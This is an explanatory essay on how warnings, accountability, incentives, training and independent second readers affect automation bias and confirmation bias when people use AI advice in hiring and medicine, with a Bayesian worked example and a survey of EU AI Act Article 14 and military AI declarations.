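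Some organisations make operators explain why they depart from a recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that this makes disagreement harder and turns the system's answer into the default. Beck and colleagues found that people working on an emissions task corrected fewer figures when each correction took extra work. Requiring a reason for accepting advice as well would even out the effort, but people might soon paste in the same sentence each time.

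### Warnings, responsibility and rewards

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested whether different instructions would make people check a hiring system more carefully. The 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two and underrated one. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

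One group read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check the ratings. Another read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. A third received only basic instructions.

The information about errors increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, participants who received it opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 for those given basic instructions. In the second, they spent about twice as long on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. They rated their own decisions more highly, but their choices were not significantly better. They averaged 4.39 correct choices out of five in each task, while the group with basic instructions averaged 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second.

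The task left little room for improvement, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five. The extra checking in the second task was also misplaced, because the chatbot transcripts did not reveal the planted errors.

The notice about responsibility did not significantly increase checking. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that participants in an experiment may already expect someone to evaluate them. Accountability worked better in an older study by Skitka and colleagues (2000), which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise. People who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance missed fewer problems and followed wrong advice less often. Making people answer only for a tracking task, an unrelated part of the job, did not help.

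*Check the box!* also compared a single matching score for each applicant with separate ratings of education, abilities and personality. People who saw the single score spent less time on the first screen (106 seconds against 181 in the first task), but they checked the other pages just as much and chose equally well. They may have moved on sooner because the first screen had less to read. The paper recommends avoiding highly aggregated scores, but its results give little support for this.

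Paying people for accuracy can help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that financial stakes made people more likely to override an AI's advice and improved their accuracy. In one comparison without financial stakes, people declined to answer 35% of the time when they had no AI advice, but only 1% of the time when they had it. With financial stakes, people who had AI advice still declined only 7% of the time. Reluctance to say "I don't know" matters in medicine because it can be the right answer and a reason to order another test. Beck and colleagues' bonus may have failed because only the most accurate tenth of participants could win it.

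### Training and second readers

People may learn more from seeing a system fail than from reading that it can fail. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which users who encountered errors during training later checked the system more. They suggest that organisations deliberately insert errors and point out the ones that people miss. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar idea, "reliance drills", which test whether employees depend too much on an AI system.

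Drills that plant wrong advice should also include correct advice that looks surprising. Otherwise employees could pass the drills by rejecting everything unusual. An organisation would also have to remove each planted error before anyone acted on it.

Work experience does not seem to replace this training. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not reported. In another study they cite, wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate.

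In another experiment, published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues tested whether training or a second person would reduce automation bias. Training about this bias made people less likely to follow wrong directives, but no less likely to miss problems that the automation had failed to report. This makes sense, because a wrong directive gives people something to question. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

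However, a crew member who watches the same screen is not an independent second reader. Suppose a system gives 100 wrong answers and the first reader accepts 40 of them. A second reader who is equally good, works alone and makes unrelated errors would accept only 16 of those 40. If she first saw that the system and her colleague agreed, she might accept 30. An independent second reading takes about as much work as the first, so a hospital may have enough staff time to do one only when the first reader and the system disagree, and for a random sample of the cases where they agree.

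### When one remedy worsens the other effect

A warning that makes people trust a system less can help with automation bias and make confirmation bias worse. Rastogi and colleagues' model of biased judgement shows how. It multiplies three ratios, each of which measures how strongly something favours one answer over the other:

final odds = (evidence)^α × (AI output)^β × (prior odds)^γ

If all three exponents are 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. Someone who anchors on the AI has a β above 1, and someone with confirmation bias has a γ above 1. The model assumes that the evidence and the AI's output are independent, which is doubtful when both come from the same X-ray.

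Suppose a physician thinks that her patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The X-ray shows something twice as likely with pneumonia as without it. The system then says "pneumonia", an answer it gives four times as often when patients have the disease. The correct odds are 0.25 × 2 × 4, or 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Now suppose a warning halves the weight that physicians give the system (β):

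| Physician | Estimate without the warning | Estimate with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the system too much weight (β = 2) | 89% | 67% |
| Weighs everything correctly | 67% | 50% |
| Gives her first opinion too much weight (γ = 2) | 33% | 20% |

The warning corrects the first physician's judgment but misleads the other two physicians. The third already wrongly thought pneumonia was unlikely, and the warning makes her more confident in that mistaken view.

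A defeater can have the same effect, because when the system correctly contradicts the physician, counterevidence on the screen gives her a reason to keep her own wrong diagnosis. Conversely, showing advice first, which helped Joaquin's investors, would make a physician more likely to follow a system's mistaken advice.

Neither Kupfer and colleagues nor Vicente and Matute, who tested warnings on a simulated diagnostic task, recorded people's opinions before the advice appeared. Their experiments therefore cannot show whether a warning makes people stick to a first impression. Researchers could test this by recording each participant's first diagnosis, warning half of the participants at random, and counting how often people in each group reject correct advice that contradicts a wrong first diagnosis.

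Calibrated confidence scores are less likely than general warnings to make operators distrust correct advice, because operators can use them to judge when to trust the system as well as when to doubt it. Replacing recommendations with flags or with the evidence alone may also reduce the system's influence, but it gives a physician with a wrong first opinion less reason to change her mind.

### Laws and declarations

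Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Developers of high-risk systems, including those used for hiring, must enable the people who oversee the systems to stay aware of this tendency, interpret the output correctly, and override it. The article calls for suitable interface tools, but it does not mention confirmation bias or specify how developers should word an output.

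Under the Act, most high-risk systems originally had to comply by 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Kupfer and colleagues' results suggest that awareness alone may achieve little. Article 14 sets a more concrete requirement for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for some police and border uses. This rule requires an independent second reader, provided that neither person sees the other's answer first.

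Military commitments are weaker. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, is not legally binding. It says that states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. It does not mention confirmation bias or how systems should present their outputs.

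Governments in the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons have also proposed measures against automation bias among operators. The eleven guiding principles that the group adopted in 2019 do not mention framing effects or confirmation bias. Under these principles, interaction between humans and machines should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law, but the principles do not specify what an operator should see on the screen.
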